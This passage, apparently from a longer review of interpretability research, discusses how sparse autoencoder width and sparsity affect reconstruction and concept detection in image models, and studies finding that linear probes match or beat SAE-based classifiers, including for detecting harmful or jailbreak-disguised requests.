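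The second score uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image editor changes a bird's plain belly to a striped one or removes an umbrella from a street scene. The latents matched to that attribute should then switch on or off.

On COCO, reconstruction error on test images fell steadily as the dictionaries widened. With CLIP, both scores for BatchTopK and TopK improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the score on edited images fell even though the error was still decreasing. JumpReLU's score declined only at 4,096 latents, and by less. This is the most direct evidence that a wider dictionary can reconstruct better yet respond less reliably to concepts people recognise.

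On CUB, by contrast, BatchTopK's error on test images rose with width, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Its matching score peaked at 512 latents and then fell, and its score on edited images followed a similar pattern. At large widths, therefore, both error and usefulness got worse. More latents lower the error of the best possible dictionary, but this doesn't hold for a dictionary fitted to too few images.

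Results for TopK SAEs on CUB give another reason to test latents by intervention instead of relying on correlation. The SAEs' matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but their score on edited images peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. The wider dictionaries had latents that agreed with the labels but did not respond when the labelled attribute itself changed, perhaps because they tracked features that often occur alongside it.

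Larger k did not help either. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, the matching score on CUB was best at k = 16 or 32 and fell sharply above that. On COCO, it was stable up to k = 32 and then declined. Under the joint law, reconstruction error should be lower at k = 64 or 128 than at k = 32.

These dictionaries were much narrower than those used on language models, and the decline on edited images was milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues also kept an L1 penalty in the training loss of their TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so shrinkage may have affected them. The results show that reconstruction error can fall without the concepts improving, but this may not happen at the same width in a language model.

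### SAEs against simpler methods

Other studies have asked whether a task requires an SAE at all. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled the 113 classification datasets that SAEBench later adopted. They compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with standard methods such as logistic regression on the original activations. They chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage, but in every condition the SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression on average across the datasets.

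Although SAEs won on some individual datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding them to a set of methods and choosing the best for each task brought no consistent improvement over a set without SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they worked hard to improve the alternative, and then the advantage disappeared.

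In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose published SAE suites use JumpReLU, reported a similar outcome in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in user requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They tested their classifiers on jailbreaks that were absent from training. They expected a classifier that used a few interpretable SAE latents to generalise well because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns. Linear classifiers on the full activation vectors did better and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

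These two results show that the benefits measured among SAEs may be too small to matter to someone who only wants a good classifier. They don't settle whether TopK is better than L1, because a TopK classifier could beat an L1 classifier on all 113 datasets and still lose to logistic regression. They also don't show that lower error is useless, since that would require comparing SAEs with different errors on the same tasks.

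### Detection and discovery

One defence of SAEs is that classification with labelled examples is an unfair test of them. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't add information, and a sparse reconstruction loses some. A classifier with enough labelled examples can learn the best direction for its task from the full vector. An SAE learns its directions without labels for the task, so its latents can help only if they make a good classifier easier to find. That is most likely when examples are scarce or the test data differ from the training data, but the two probing studies tested for an advantage under these conditions too.

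A better use for SAEs may be to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label. Logistic regression needs a concept and examples of it, whereas a researcher can look through an SAE's latents with no particular concept in mind. Tests based on existing labels don't measure such discoveries. If a latent in one of the image SAEs captures a real pattern that the annotators didn't list, the matching score doesn't count it.

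This defence is plausible but needs evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on finding spurious correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets, two tasks close to discovery. SAEs looked useful for both at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. The researchers accept that SAEs may help on other tasks and that future versions may be more useful, but they want to see measurable improvements on practical problems rather than more evidence from reconstruction error.

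To test whether the scaling law predicts usefulness, experimenters could give researchers SAEs of several widths with the same k and ask them to find properties of a model that the experimenters know but have not revealed. If researchers made more correct discoveries with SAEs that had lower reconstruction error, the law would help predict how large a dictionary is worth training. A control group would also need to search for the same properties without an SAE.
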